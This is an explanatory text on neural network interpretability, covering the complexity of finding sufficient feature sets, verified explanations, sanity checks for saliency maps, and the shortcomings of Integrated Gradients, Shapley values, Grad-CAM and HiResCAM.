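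- **Every permitted replacement:** the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder still. Someone has to find a set for which no replacement changes the label, and even checking one proposed set is a hard problem.
- **Random replacements:** the problem is NP^PP-hard. Checking a proposed set exactly means working out what proportion of all replacements preserve the label.

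With n features, even finding a robustly sufficient set guaranteed to be within a factor of roughly √n of the smallest is also Σ₂ᴾ-hard. These are worst-case results, so the problem may be much easier for a particular network.

Additive networks are one such exception, because their features don't interact. Suppose a model's score is 6 points above the cut-off, and freeing each of four features could lower it by at most 1, 2, 3 and 5 points. Freeing the first three lowers the score by at most 6 points, which leaves one feature in the set. If we free the 5-point feature first, we can then free only the 1-point feature, so two features remain. Both sets are minimal, but freeing features in order of increasing possible loss always gives a smallest set. The 2026 method for additive models uses a verifier to bound each loss closely enough to sort the features, then finds the stopping point by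 binary search.

This simple calculation can fail when features interact. In an example from Refaeli and colleagues, a model sums two terms, one that depends on x1 and x2 and another that depends on x2 and x3. With x1 and x3 fixed, the terms are −2 and 3 when x2 is 0, and 3 and −2 when x2 is 1. The total is 1 either way, so x2 can safely vary. But adding the worst value of each term gives −4, which wrongly suggests that the label could change. Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is again Σ₂ᴾ-hard, even if the number of features in each term has a fixed limit. The problem remains manageable when the interactions divide the features into small, separate groups.

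### Allowing a small chance of failure

A probabilistic sufficient set only has to preserve the output with probability at least δ. Writing z for an input drawn from a chosen distribution, S qualifies if

Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ

In the three-input example, let each free input be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Keeping only x1 preserves the output unless x2 and x3 are both 0, so the output is preserved with probability 0.75. The set {x1} therefore passes at δ = 0.7, although it isn't sufficient in the strict sense. Keeping nothing preserves the output with probability 0.625, so even the empty set passes at δ = 0.6.

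Removing features one at a time works less well under this definition, because fixing an extra feature can lower the probability. Take f = (not x1) or x2 at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. If both inputs vary, the output is 1 in three of four cases. If x1 is fixed at 1 and only x2 varies, the proportion falls to one half. Suppose δ = 0.7 and an algorithm tries to free x2 first. One half is below δ, so the algorithm keeps x2 fixed and then frees x1. It returns {x2}, even though the empty set also meets the threshold.

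Exact probabilities are hard to compute but easy to estimate by sampling. If 1,000 random replacements all preserve the label, the true failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided those samples were not used to choose the set. This works for a network of any size and is enough for many purposes. However, the estimate applies only to the chosen distribution, and it doesn't rule out a rare replacement that changes the label, which is what an attacker would look for.

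### What researchers can prove today

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) tests networks with 20 to about 230,000 activations (non-linear units such as ReLUs). The results below are for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. A pixel is "unresolved" if the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample for it.

| Activations | ε | Pixels in the set, out of 1,024 | Unresolved pixels | Time per image |
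|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2/255 | 204 | not reported | 14 seconds |
| 24,600 | 8/255 | 462 | 252 | 19 minutes |
| 230,000 | 16/255 | 733 | 266 | 1 hour 49 minutes |

The set sizes aren't directly comparable because the ranges differ, and the last row is an average over only three images. The two larger networks were also trained to make robustness easier to prove.

For these two networks, De Palma and colleagues use a modified definition that lets unresolved pixels vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. With the standard definition, computing a set for the largest network took just over seven hours per image. The average set had 731 pixels, and the verifier found no counterexamples, so it hadn't shown that any of those pixels had to be in the set.

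The modified definition can include features that aren't needed. In the paper's worked example, it returns features 6, 7, 8 and 9, although the standard procedure proves that 6, 7 and 9 are enough. A counterexample found while unresolved features are also varying doesn't show that the final set needs the feature being tested.

Other researchers make the queries themselves easier. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges units that behave alike into a smaller network and tracks the largest error this could cause, so any set proven sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the method tries a possible counterexample on the original network, and if that is inconclusive, it undoes some of the merging. The method reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for digits and from about 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. With a 100-second limit, the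 average set for digits shrank from 409 to 204 pixels.

FAME avoids checking most pixels one by one. It calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could help a rival class, adds up the limits for a whole batch, and frees the batch if the total can't change the label. Boumazouza and colleagues compared it with VeriX+, a leading earlier method. Running VeriX+ after FAME reduced the average set for a convolutional digit network from 160 to 114 pixels and the time from 57 to 34 seconds. They write that FAME consistently gives smaller sets, but on one of their four networks the average rose from 313 to 333 pixels. They also report the first formal explanations for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, although these may contain pixels that a more exact verifier could remove.

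For additive models, researchers can prove that a set is the smallest possible, which makes it easier to judge other ways of choosing features. The 2026 study compared its results with minimal sets from the one-by-one method, which went through the features either in a fixed order or in an order based on how sensitive the prediction is to each one.

| Dataset | Fixed order | Sensitivity order | Smallest possible |
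|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 16.6 features | 16.3 | 4.0 |
| Credit | 12.4 features | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 15.6 features | 9.5 | 5.6 |

The sensitivity ranking leads to nearly the best answer on one dataset and hardly helps on another. This shows that a sensitivity ranking can be a poor guide to the smallest set even when features don't interact, although the comparison didn't test Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM. The new method was much faster than both alternatives on the first two datasets but slower on HELOC, where it took 318 seconds compared with 146 for the fixed order.

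Refaeli and colleagues extend these guarantees to models in which pairs of features interact, as long as the interacting groups stay small. On HELOC, their average set contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for two one-by-one methods. Their search took about 12 minutes, while the other two methods took 50 or more.

Another approach is to train a network to produce its own sufficient sets. The networks in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* give a prediction and a score for every feature, and the features above a threshold form the set. During training, the network also processes a version of the input with everything outside the set replaced, and is penalised for label changes and large sets. Bassan and colleagues report small, faithful sets with little loss of accuracy, using much less computation than searching for sets after training. However, for robust sufficiency they choose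 the replacements with an adversarial attack, and a failed attack doesn't prove that no replacement would change the label. The method also can't explain an existing network without retraining it.

### Large sets, many sets and large networks

A set of 733 pixels out of 1,024 is too large to tell a person much. It is this large partly because the verifier left more than a third of those pixels unresolved, and better methods have produced smaller sets on other networks. But a network may also rely on information spread across the whole image, in which case even the smallest set will be large. Sets are much easier to read for tabular data, where four or five features can be enough.

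Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) argue in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* that one set can leave out too much, while a list of all the valid sets can be too long to understand. They therefore combine the sets into an importance score for each feature, but this loses information about which features work together. In the three-input example, suppose {x3} and {x1, x2} each have one point to divide equally among their members. Then x3 gets 1 and the others get 0.5 each, and the scores don't show that x1 needs x2.

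The most serious limitation is network size. De Palma and colleagues write that explanations still take around an hour per image for networks with tens of millions of parameters, even when those networks were trained to be easy to verify. Their experiments cover only feedforward ReLU networks, and they expect other architectures to need further advances in verification. Bassan and colleagues also acknowledge in the 2026 paper that verification doesn't yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

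Someone who already has a candidate set from a map or a search can avoid most of the computation, because checking that the set is sufficient takes one query instead of one per feature. For a small network, this is a practical way to prove that a tested set is sufficient, but for a large network even that one query may time out.

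## Do the maps depend on what the model has learned?

A map that doesn't depend on the model can't show the model's evidence, even if it looks sensible. For example, an edge detector marks places in a photograph where the brightness changes sharply, without using the classifier at all. Given a photograph of a dog, it outlines the ears, eyes and nose, and many people would accept the result as an explanation of the label "dog". The outline would be the same even if the classifier relied on the lawn in the background.

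Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that the maps from some saliency methods depend little on what the model has learned. Networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks, both by eye and by numerical measures. The researchers expanded the paper into a longer study the same year, and the longer study's two tests are now widely known as sanity checks.

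### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. The researchers start with the top layer, which computes the class scores, and work down until the whole network is random, making a new map for the same image after each step. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't depend much on the weights they replaced.

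In the second test, the researchers shuffle the training labels, so that they have nothing to do with the images, and train a network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. A map that reflects what a network has learned should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels. The researchers ran this test on small networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothing.

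They compared maps by eye and with three measures. The first, Spearman rank correlation, compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, and they computed it both with and without the signs of the scores. The second, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the local patterns in two images. The third compares the directions of their edges. As a control, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and every measure was within 0.002 of zero.

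The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed when the higher layers became random. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The signs of its scores changed, but without the signs, the maps still looked like the original image.

One example in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" is a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. Guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for one with completely random weights. A radiologist couldn't have told from the map whether the network had learned anything. Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine detail from guided backpropagation, so the result also casts doubt on the user studies by Selvaraju and colleagues, in which people judged networks from Guided Grad-CAM images.

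The researchers later found a bug in their guided backpropagation experiments, reran them, and reported that the results and conclusions stayed the same. Before the study appeared at the NeurIPS conference, a reviewer had asked whether they had implemented the method correctly, and had noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps seemed identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps. It isn't clear whether the same bug caused the match.

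### How an untrained network can outline an object

The longer study uses a network with a single convolutional layer to explain the resemblance to edge detection. The argument also works for one row of pixels. Suppose that, for each pair of neighbouring pixels, a filter doubles the right-hand pixel and subtracts the left-hand one. The network applies a ReLU to each result and adds up the outputs. On the row 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, the filter gives 5, 5, −3, 1 and 1, and the ReLU turns −3 into 0.

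The slopes for the four inner pixels are 1, 2, −1 and 1. In the flat areas, both filter positions that cover a pixel are active, so the slope is 2 − 1 = 1. At the edge between the third and fourth pixels, one filter position is inactive, which changes the slope on both sides. The gradient therefore marks the edge, even though the network is untrained and its weights, 2 and −1, are arbitrary.

In a deep network, the plain gradient map is noisy, which helps it change visibly when the weights change. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals during the backward pass, and its maps are cleaner and look more like line drawings.

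### Multiplying by the input

Integrated Gradients maps still resemble the image, but for a different reason. The method multiplies each average slope by the difference between the input and the baseline, and that difference comes from the photograph. With a black baseline, the map of a randomised network is roughly the photograph multiplied by noise.

In *A Note about*, a reply to the short paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) show how strongly this affects the numbers. Both helped invent Integrated Gradients, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their calculations are easy to check. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black and score zero for every network. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation between two maps, which is above 0.8 even when only half the values are zero in both maps and the rest are random positive numbers.

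When they left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was random, and it settled at about 0.4. They traced the remaining correlation to multiplying the slopes by the input. When two random sets of slopes are each multiplied by the same digit, the absolute values of the results have an average correlation of 0.424.

Ignoring the signs hides differences between the maps. Suppose the trained network gives two pixels scores of 5 and −1, and the randomised network gives them −5 and 1. A different pixel supports the class in each map, but the maps are identical without signs. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs and all the pixels, the correlation fell to zero. They add that this shows only that the original analysis hadn't proved the method insensitive, not that the method is trustworthy.

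Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested the effect of the multiplication directly. They randomised an Inception network and computed Integrated Gradients with and without this last step. Without it, the SSIM between the original and later maps was almost half as high, and the maps looked random from the third layer onwards. The pattern was similar when they repeated the measurement on ten images, though that is a small sample.

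The same researchers found much less of a problem with text. They trained BERT, a language model, to recognise positive and negative film reviews. After randomisation, the maps' median similarity was close to zero, with or without the multiplication. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and Integrated Gradients adds up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores tend to cancel, so little of the input's structure survives.

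Kokhlikyan and colleagues usefully recommend looking at a map both with and without the multiplication. Always leaving it out would be a mistake, because the scores would lose completeness and would no longer reflect how far each input is from its baseline. An auditor who sees a dog's outline in an Integrated Gradients map should give the outline little weight, since it may come from the photograph. The signs and sizes of the scores inside the outline are more informative.

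### Does the choice of task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the tests. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so trained and random networks both respond to it. A good map of the trained network should highlight the digit, but a map of the random network may look similar even if the saliency method works perfectly. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show one object in the middle.

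They describe the task as a confounder, a common cause that can distort a comparison. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to compare the maps. To separate these effects, they removed the bottom half of half the digits and trained a network to pick out the damaged ones. They then made maps for complete digits. The guided backpropagation maps for this network clearly differed from those for a random network.

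This disproves the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned, but it is less reassuring for someone explaining an ordinary photograph. If the method gives nearly the same map of that photograph for a trained network and a random one, the map can't distinguish the two networks, even if the method does better on specially designed tasks. The X-ray example is still a serious problem.

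### Problems with the measurements

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the test rewards noisy maps. Their criticism concerns SSIM, which for two matching patches A and B is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is a patch's average value, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the patches are unrelated, σ_AB is zero. When both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01, the second factor is then 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005, compared with about 0.50 when σ_AB is 0.5. The randomisation test counts low similarity as success, so a program that filled its maps with random numbers would get an excellent score without using the network.

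The plain gradient is deterministic, so the same network and image always give the same map. If the map changes when only the weights change, it must depend on the weights. But gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, and much of the change in the map may have little to do with the prediction. A lower SSIM between the two maps therefore doesn't show that one method is better than another.

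Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the top down, because this leaves the lower layers intact until late in the test. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, the layers above can't respond to it either, whatever their weights. A faithful map should therefore give that patch a low score both before and after the upper layers are randomised.

Strong activations also tend to stay important after the upper layers have lost everything they learned. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives signals from two groups of equal size, and every signal in the first group is at least ten times as strong as any in the second. If the first group makes a positive contribution, the chance that the second group matches it is about 3% or less, according to their theorem. The areas with the strongest signals will therefore usually dominate both the output and the map.

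Randomising one layer has little effect on the output of some networks. ResNets, for example, contain skip connections, which carry signals around a layer as well as through it. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. A saliency map that changed completely would therefore have exaggerated the change in the network's output.

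They then compared the randomisation test with a replay, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the randomisation test's ranking. Several of these researchers had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so they too had an interest in the result. The replay also lacks an important control, a plain edge detector. Because blurring destroys edges, an edge detector might also have found patches that lower the prediction when blurred.

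They recommend using randomisation as a yes-or-no test, not as a ranking. This seems right, and it keeps the basic idea of the sanity checks. Hedström and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, try to fix the measurements instead. One of their two versions averages out noise before comparing maps. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is randomised, instead of comparing maps.

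### Maps for different classes

A map can depend on the model's learned parameters and still show little about a particular class. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but for a given image it combines the same feature maps for every class and changes only the weight given to each. Suppose two feature maps have values of (10, 8, 1) and (0, 1, 2) at three positions. If the weights for "terrier" are 1 and 0.5, its heatmap is (10, 8.5, 2). If the weights for "poodle" are 0.8 and 1, its heatmap is (8, 7.4, 2.8). The first feature map's large values dominate both sums, so the heatmaps look much the same.

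Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured how often this happens. They sampled 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each network and kept the ones it classified correctly. For each photograph, they made one map for the network's first choice of class and another for its second, then compared the top 5% of pixels in the two maps. Two unrelated maps would share about 5% of these pixels, but the researchers tested only whether the median overlap was below 50%, a much easier standard to meet. A p-value under 0.05 in the table means that the method met this standard. Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM are two more variants of Grad-CAM.

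| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

The five existing methods missed the standard in 10 of 20 cases, and Grad-CAM missed it on three of the four networks. A p-value of 1 means the overlap was usually above 50%, because the test is only for overlap below that level. The good results for DenseNet depend on which layer supplies the feature maps. When the researchers switched from its last convolutional layer to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, all the existing methods except Score-CAM failed.

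Overlap isn't always a fault, because a network's first two choices are often similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, and the same face may be good evidence for both. Selvaraju and colleagues showed that Grad-CAM can separate classes when they belong to different objects, such as a cat and a dog in one photograph. The test would be more convincing if it used only images where the evidence for the two classes is known to be in different places.

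Williamson and colleagues propose a method called CASE, which adjusts the gradients that Grad-CAM uses as weights. It removes the part of the chosen class's gradient that is shared with the three classes the network most often confuses with it. For example, if the gradient for the chosen class is (3, 1) and the average for the other three is (1, 0), CASE removes the part along (1, 0) and keeps (0, 1).

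CASE makes the maps more distinct, but the pixels it highlights don't clearly matter more to the network than those other methods highlight. On ResNet, removing the top 5% of pixels lowered the network's confidence by an average of 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On VGG, the drop was 0.132 with CASE and 0.154 with LayerCAM. The features that distinguish a terrier from a poodle may be a small part of what makes the network answer "terrier".

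### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by building a task where they know what the network must use. Yona and Greenfeld added shapes to some MNIST digits and trained two networks on the same pictures, one to identify the digit and the other to identify the shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. In the examples they show, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

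They ran a similar test with pairs of photographs placed in random positions. One photograph showed an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, and the other showed an irrelevant object, such as a baboon. After training, a ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps highlighted the espresso, while the maps for a random network, and for the same network before this training, covered both photographs. These are good signs for both methods, but the researchers judged the maps by eye and knew where to look, and the objects were large and separate.

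A harder test adds a false cue to the training data, one that predicts the label but has nothing to do with the object. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo et al. trained networks on pictures whose backgrounds predicted the label. The maps could reveal that the networks were using the background, but people who looked at the maps failed to identify the defective networks from them and relied mainly on the networks' predictions.

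Adebayo and other researchers followed this up in 2022 with users who don't know which false cue to look for. The maps were ineffective for them, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some maps also suggested that a network was using the cue when it wasn't. This fits the success of the maps with the doctor and nurse classifier, where they highlighted faces and hairstyles, which are easy to recognise as a possible source of bias. An auditor who already suspects that a classifier relies on the snow behind a polar bear may find support in a map, but could also hide the snow and run the classifier again.

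### What a method gains by passing

A map that ignores the weights must be the same for a network that recognises polar bears by their fur and one that recognises them by the snow, so it can't be correct for both. It may still happen to highlight a sufficient set, and a replay would confirm this, but the map alone would be no reason to expect it.

Passing the randomisation test shows that a map depends on what the model has learned, but little else. In the two-input model f = 10·x1 + x2, the plain gradient changes whenever the weights change, so it passes perfectly, even though x1, the input it ranked first, supplied less than a tenth of the score. The test also can't show whether the highlighted inputs are sufficient for the output, because that requires running the network on a partial input, which the test never does.

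The researchers still disagree about whether a method like guided backpropagation, which fails the sanity check on ordinary photographs but does well in some replays, shows anything specific to the network. One experiment could largely settle this. Researchers would train many copies of the same network on realistic pictures that each contain two objects, with labels that force half of the copies to use one object and half the other. They would confirm by replay which object is sufficient for each copy. People who didn't know the answer would then try to identify that object from the copy's maps and from two controls, an edge detector's output and an untrained network's maps. If guided backpropagation did no better than the controls, it probably succeeds in replays because it outlines edges. If it did clearly better, the failed sanity check would be a poor reason to reject it.

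## Can importance scores show which evidence is enough?

A saliency map may depend on everything a network has learned and still not show which parts of the input would be enough on their own. In one kind of model, though, we can identify those parts from the importance scores alone.

### Models whose inputs don't interact

Suppose the target score is a constant plus a separate function of each input:

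f(x) = c + g_1(x_1) + … + g_n(x_n)

The functions can curve or level off, but no input changes the effect of another. In such a model, the baseline score plus the Integrated Gradients scores of the inputs in S equals f(x_S), the score the model gives when it receives only S. The proof takes two lines:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (dg_i/dx_i)(x′_i + α(x_i − x′_i)) dα = g_i(x_i) − g_i(x′_i)

f(x′) + Σ_{i∈S} IG_i = c + Σ_{i∈S} g_i(x_i) + Σ_{i∉S} g_i(x′_i) = f(x_S)

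The first line holds because adding up the slopes of a one-input function gives its total change. In the second line, adding an input's score replaces that input's baseline term with its real one, and the inputs outside S keep their baseline terms.

For f = min(1, x1) + 0.5·x2² at the input (2, 2), with a baseline of zero, the Integrated Gradients scores are 1 for x1 and 2 for x2. These equal the model's outputs when it is given each input alone, with the other set to zero. Neither the plain gradient, (0, 2), nor the gradient times the input, (0, 4), matches both outputs.

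Other methods share this property with Integrated Gradients. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a function uses only one input, any method that satisfies completeness and the dummy axiom must assign that input the entire change in the function's output from the baseline. Linearity extends the result to sums of such functions, so Shapley values have the property too. An auditor of an additive model could add inputs in order of importance until the model's score was high enough, and no smaller set would be enough. This works only for the baseline used to compute the importance scores and doesn't prove robust sufficiency.

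Image classifiers are far from additive. A brown pixel contributes nothing to "dog" by itself, because the network detects an ear or a nose from groups of neighbouring pixels.

### The same scores for "either" and "both"

The table shows what goes wrong with importance scores when inputs interact. It compares three two-input models at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). In the first, either input alone is enough for the model's full score, while the second needs both. The third averages the two inputs, so it is additive.

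| | min(1, x1 + x2) | x1 · x2 | (x1 + x2)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with both inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with only x1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Score with only x2 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Integrated Gradients | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Shapley values | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Plain gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |

Along the Integrated Gradients path, both inputs equal α. In the "either" model, each slope is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so the average is ½. In the "both" model, the slope for x1 is x2, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and also averages ½. Any other method that satisfies completeness and symmetry would also give each input a score of ½, because each model's output rises by 1 in total and the two inputs play interchangeable roles.

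The additive formula predicts that x1 alone will give ½, but the "either" model gives 1 and the "both" model gives 0. The errors arise because Integrated Gradients measures the slope for x1 while x2 is also moving towards its real value, whereas f(x_S) depends on the slope for x1 while x2 stays at its baseline. If the inputs repeat each other's information, the slope for x1 shrinks as x2 rises, and the importance scores understate what x1 can do alone. If the inputs depend on each other, the scores overstate it. A large network contains both kinds of interaction, so the scores could understate or overstate what a given set of pixels can do alone.

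Shapley values also fail to distinguish the "either" model from the "both" model, but for a different reason. With two inputs, an input's Shapley value is the average of the gain from adding it to the baseline and the loss from removing it when both are present. When the score runs from 0 to 1, these are the input's sufficiency and necessity. x1 has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0 in the "either" model and the reverse in the "both" model, so its Shapley value is ½ in each.

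*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* proves that a set of input features that is almost sufficient and almost necessary must have a high Shapley value. This value comes from a game in which the set and the rest of the input are the two players, and the payoff is higher the closer the model's output is to the original. A middling value leaves it unclear whether the set is sufficient or necessary. Calculating the value also requires running the model on the set alone, which directly tests whether the set is sufficient.

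The plain gradient distinguishes the first two models in the table, but unhelpfully, giving zeros to the inputs that are each enough and ones to the inputs that aren't. The pattern is also unreliable, since other models reverse it. The function x1² + x2² − x1·x2 is another "either" model, since each input alone gives 1, but its gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1). The function min(1, 2·x1·x2) is another "both" model, but its gradient at (1, 1) is (0, 0).

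### What Grad-CAM averages away

Grad-CAM can also give the same importance to a location that raises the class score and one that lowers it. Suppose the last convolutional layer has one feature map with values of 1 at two locations, and the class score is 3 times the first value minus the second, which is 2. Grad-CAM averages the slopes, 3 and −1, to get 1, and multiplies both values by that average, so its map is (1, 1). Yet setting the second value to zero would raise the score from 2 to 3.

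Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace the fault to this averaging step. Grad-CAM can enlarge, shrink or flip a feature map as a whole, but it can't treat one location differently from another. HiResCAM, their replacement, multiplies each value by its own slope before adding up the feature maps:

L^c = Σ_k (∂y^c/∂A^k) ⊙ A^k

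In the example, this gives (3, −1). Both maps add up to 2, so checking the total wouldn't have exposed Grad-CAM's error.

HiResCAM is exact at the last convolutional layer of a network that has only one fully connected layer after it. The class score is then a weighted sum of the values in the feature maps plus a constant, which makes it an additive model of those values. If someone keeps a set of locations and sets the others to zero, the new class score is the constant plus the HiResCAM values at the locations that remain. (This applies to the map with its negative values, which people usually remove for display.)

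Many popular networks don't benefit from the repair. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets average each feature map before the final layer, as CAM requires, so the two methods give the same heatmap. For networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, Draelos and Carin say neither method has a guarantee.

To compare the methods, the researchers modified a ResNet and a DenseNet to remove the averaging, then trained them on a set of everyday photographs. HiResCAM's distance from the locations the model used was zero for every class, but only because the researchers calculated those locations with the same formula. Workers also compared 250 pairs of maps and, for most classes, found the Grad-CAM maps bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. On the modified ResNet, Grad-CAM overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines (31.8% versus 29.1%). People would therefore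 probably trust Grad-CAM's maps more, even though they don't accurately reflect the class score.

In chest scans, the same fault made it seem that a model had used the heart and body wall to detect lung problems. The HiResCAM maps for the same predictions highlighted the lungs.

As with DD-CAM, even an exact result for the last layer doesn't identify sufficient pixels. In VGG-16, each value in the first layer depends on a 3-by-3 square of pixels. Each value in the second layer depends on a 3-by-3 square of first-layer values, and therefore on 5 by 5 pixels. The network has thirteen such layers and halves the grid four times between them. Each value in the last one can therefore depend on a square 196 pixels wide, in a photograph 224 pixels wide.

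Suppose two neighbouring pixels, p1 and p2, both equal 1. The grid location over p1 computes ReLU(p1 + p2 − 1), the location over p2 is always 0, and the class score equals the value at the first location. HiResCAM correctly gives (1, 0). Enlarged and laid over the photograph, this map highlights p1 and not p2. But if p1 stays at 1 and p2 is set to 0, the score is ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0, because the highlighted location needs both pixels.

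### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what someone can infer about a model's behaviour near the input from the importance scores alone. One of their tasks is algorithmic recourse, which means finding out what a person should change to get a better result. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would improve their chances. Another task is to find out whether a feature that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray, affects the prediction.

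In each task, one feature moves by up to a distance δ from its actual value while the others stay fixed, and the user has to decide between two possible behaviours. The score might rise or fall, for instance, or it might change or stay constant. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The method satisfies completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP (a popular method based on Shapley values) do.
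- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the user is asking about. A black baseline does, unless the pixel is nearly black already.
- The possible models include functions that follow either behaviour inside the range and consist of simple straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

Let p be the user's lowest chance of being right across models with the first behaviour, and q the lowest chance across models with the second. By the theorem, p + q can't exceed 1, whatever rule the user applies to the scores. A user who ignores the scores can already reach 1 by tossing a coin (½ + ½) or always giving the same answer (1 + 0), so the scores guarantee no improvement on guessing.

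Two models with a single input, x, show how the proof works. The input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know whether the model's output rises or falls as x goes from 0.9 to 1.1. The first model is f(x) = x. The second rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls to 0.9 at x = 1.1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. Increasing x slightly from 1 raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second, but a user who sees only the score must treat them alike. If the user answers "rises" with probability p, they will be right about the first model with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p.

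Bilodeau and colleagues can combine any behaviour inside the range of interest with any importance score by changing the function's shape somewhere between the baseline and that range. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a feature must have the same score in a model that ignores all the others as in the one-input model.

The theorem limits how much users can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity.

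What the theorem implies about sufficiency depends on what replaces the removed features. The two models in the example have only one input, so they are additive, and the importance score correctly predicts what happens when the baseline replaces that input. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out using the scores to judge sufficiency against that baseline, and the "either" and "both" models are a better argument against doing so. Robust sufficiency requires the other features to fix the model's output while one feature varies within a range. The watermark task is to determine whether they do, and the theorem shows that Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores alone can't settle this.

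Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can reliably show whether the model's score responds to small enough changes in a feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP can fail even for such small changes, because their attributions still depend on the model's behaviour near a distant baseline.

The theorem considers the least favourable model, and trained networks may behave better. The first of Bilodeau and colleagues' two answers to this objection concerns functions of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a is a random number from a normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the importance score at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope for between 25% and 50% of these functions.

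Their second answer is an experiment on five tabular datasets and three small-image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and tested every method on 20 examples. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

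The tabular results are more convincing than the image results. On images, the researchers tested ten individual pixels at a time, but people reading a heatmap usually want to know about a region, not whether one pixel should be slightly brighter. The experiment doesn't show how well the scores would work for regions.

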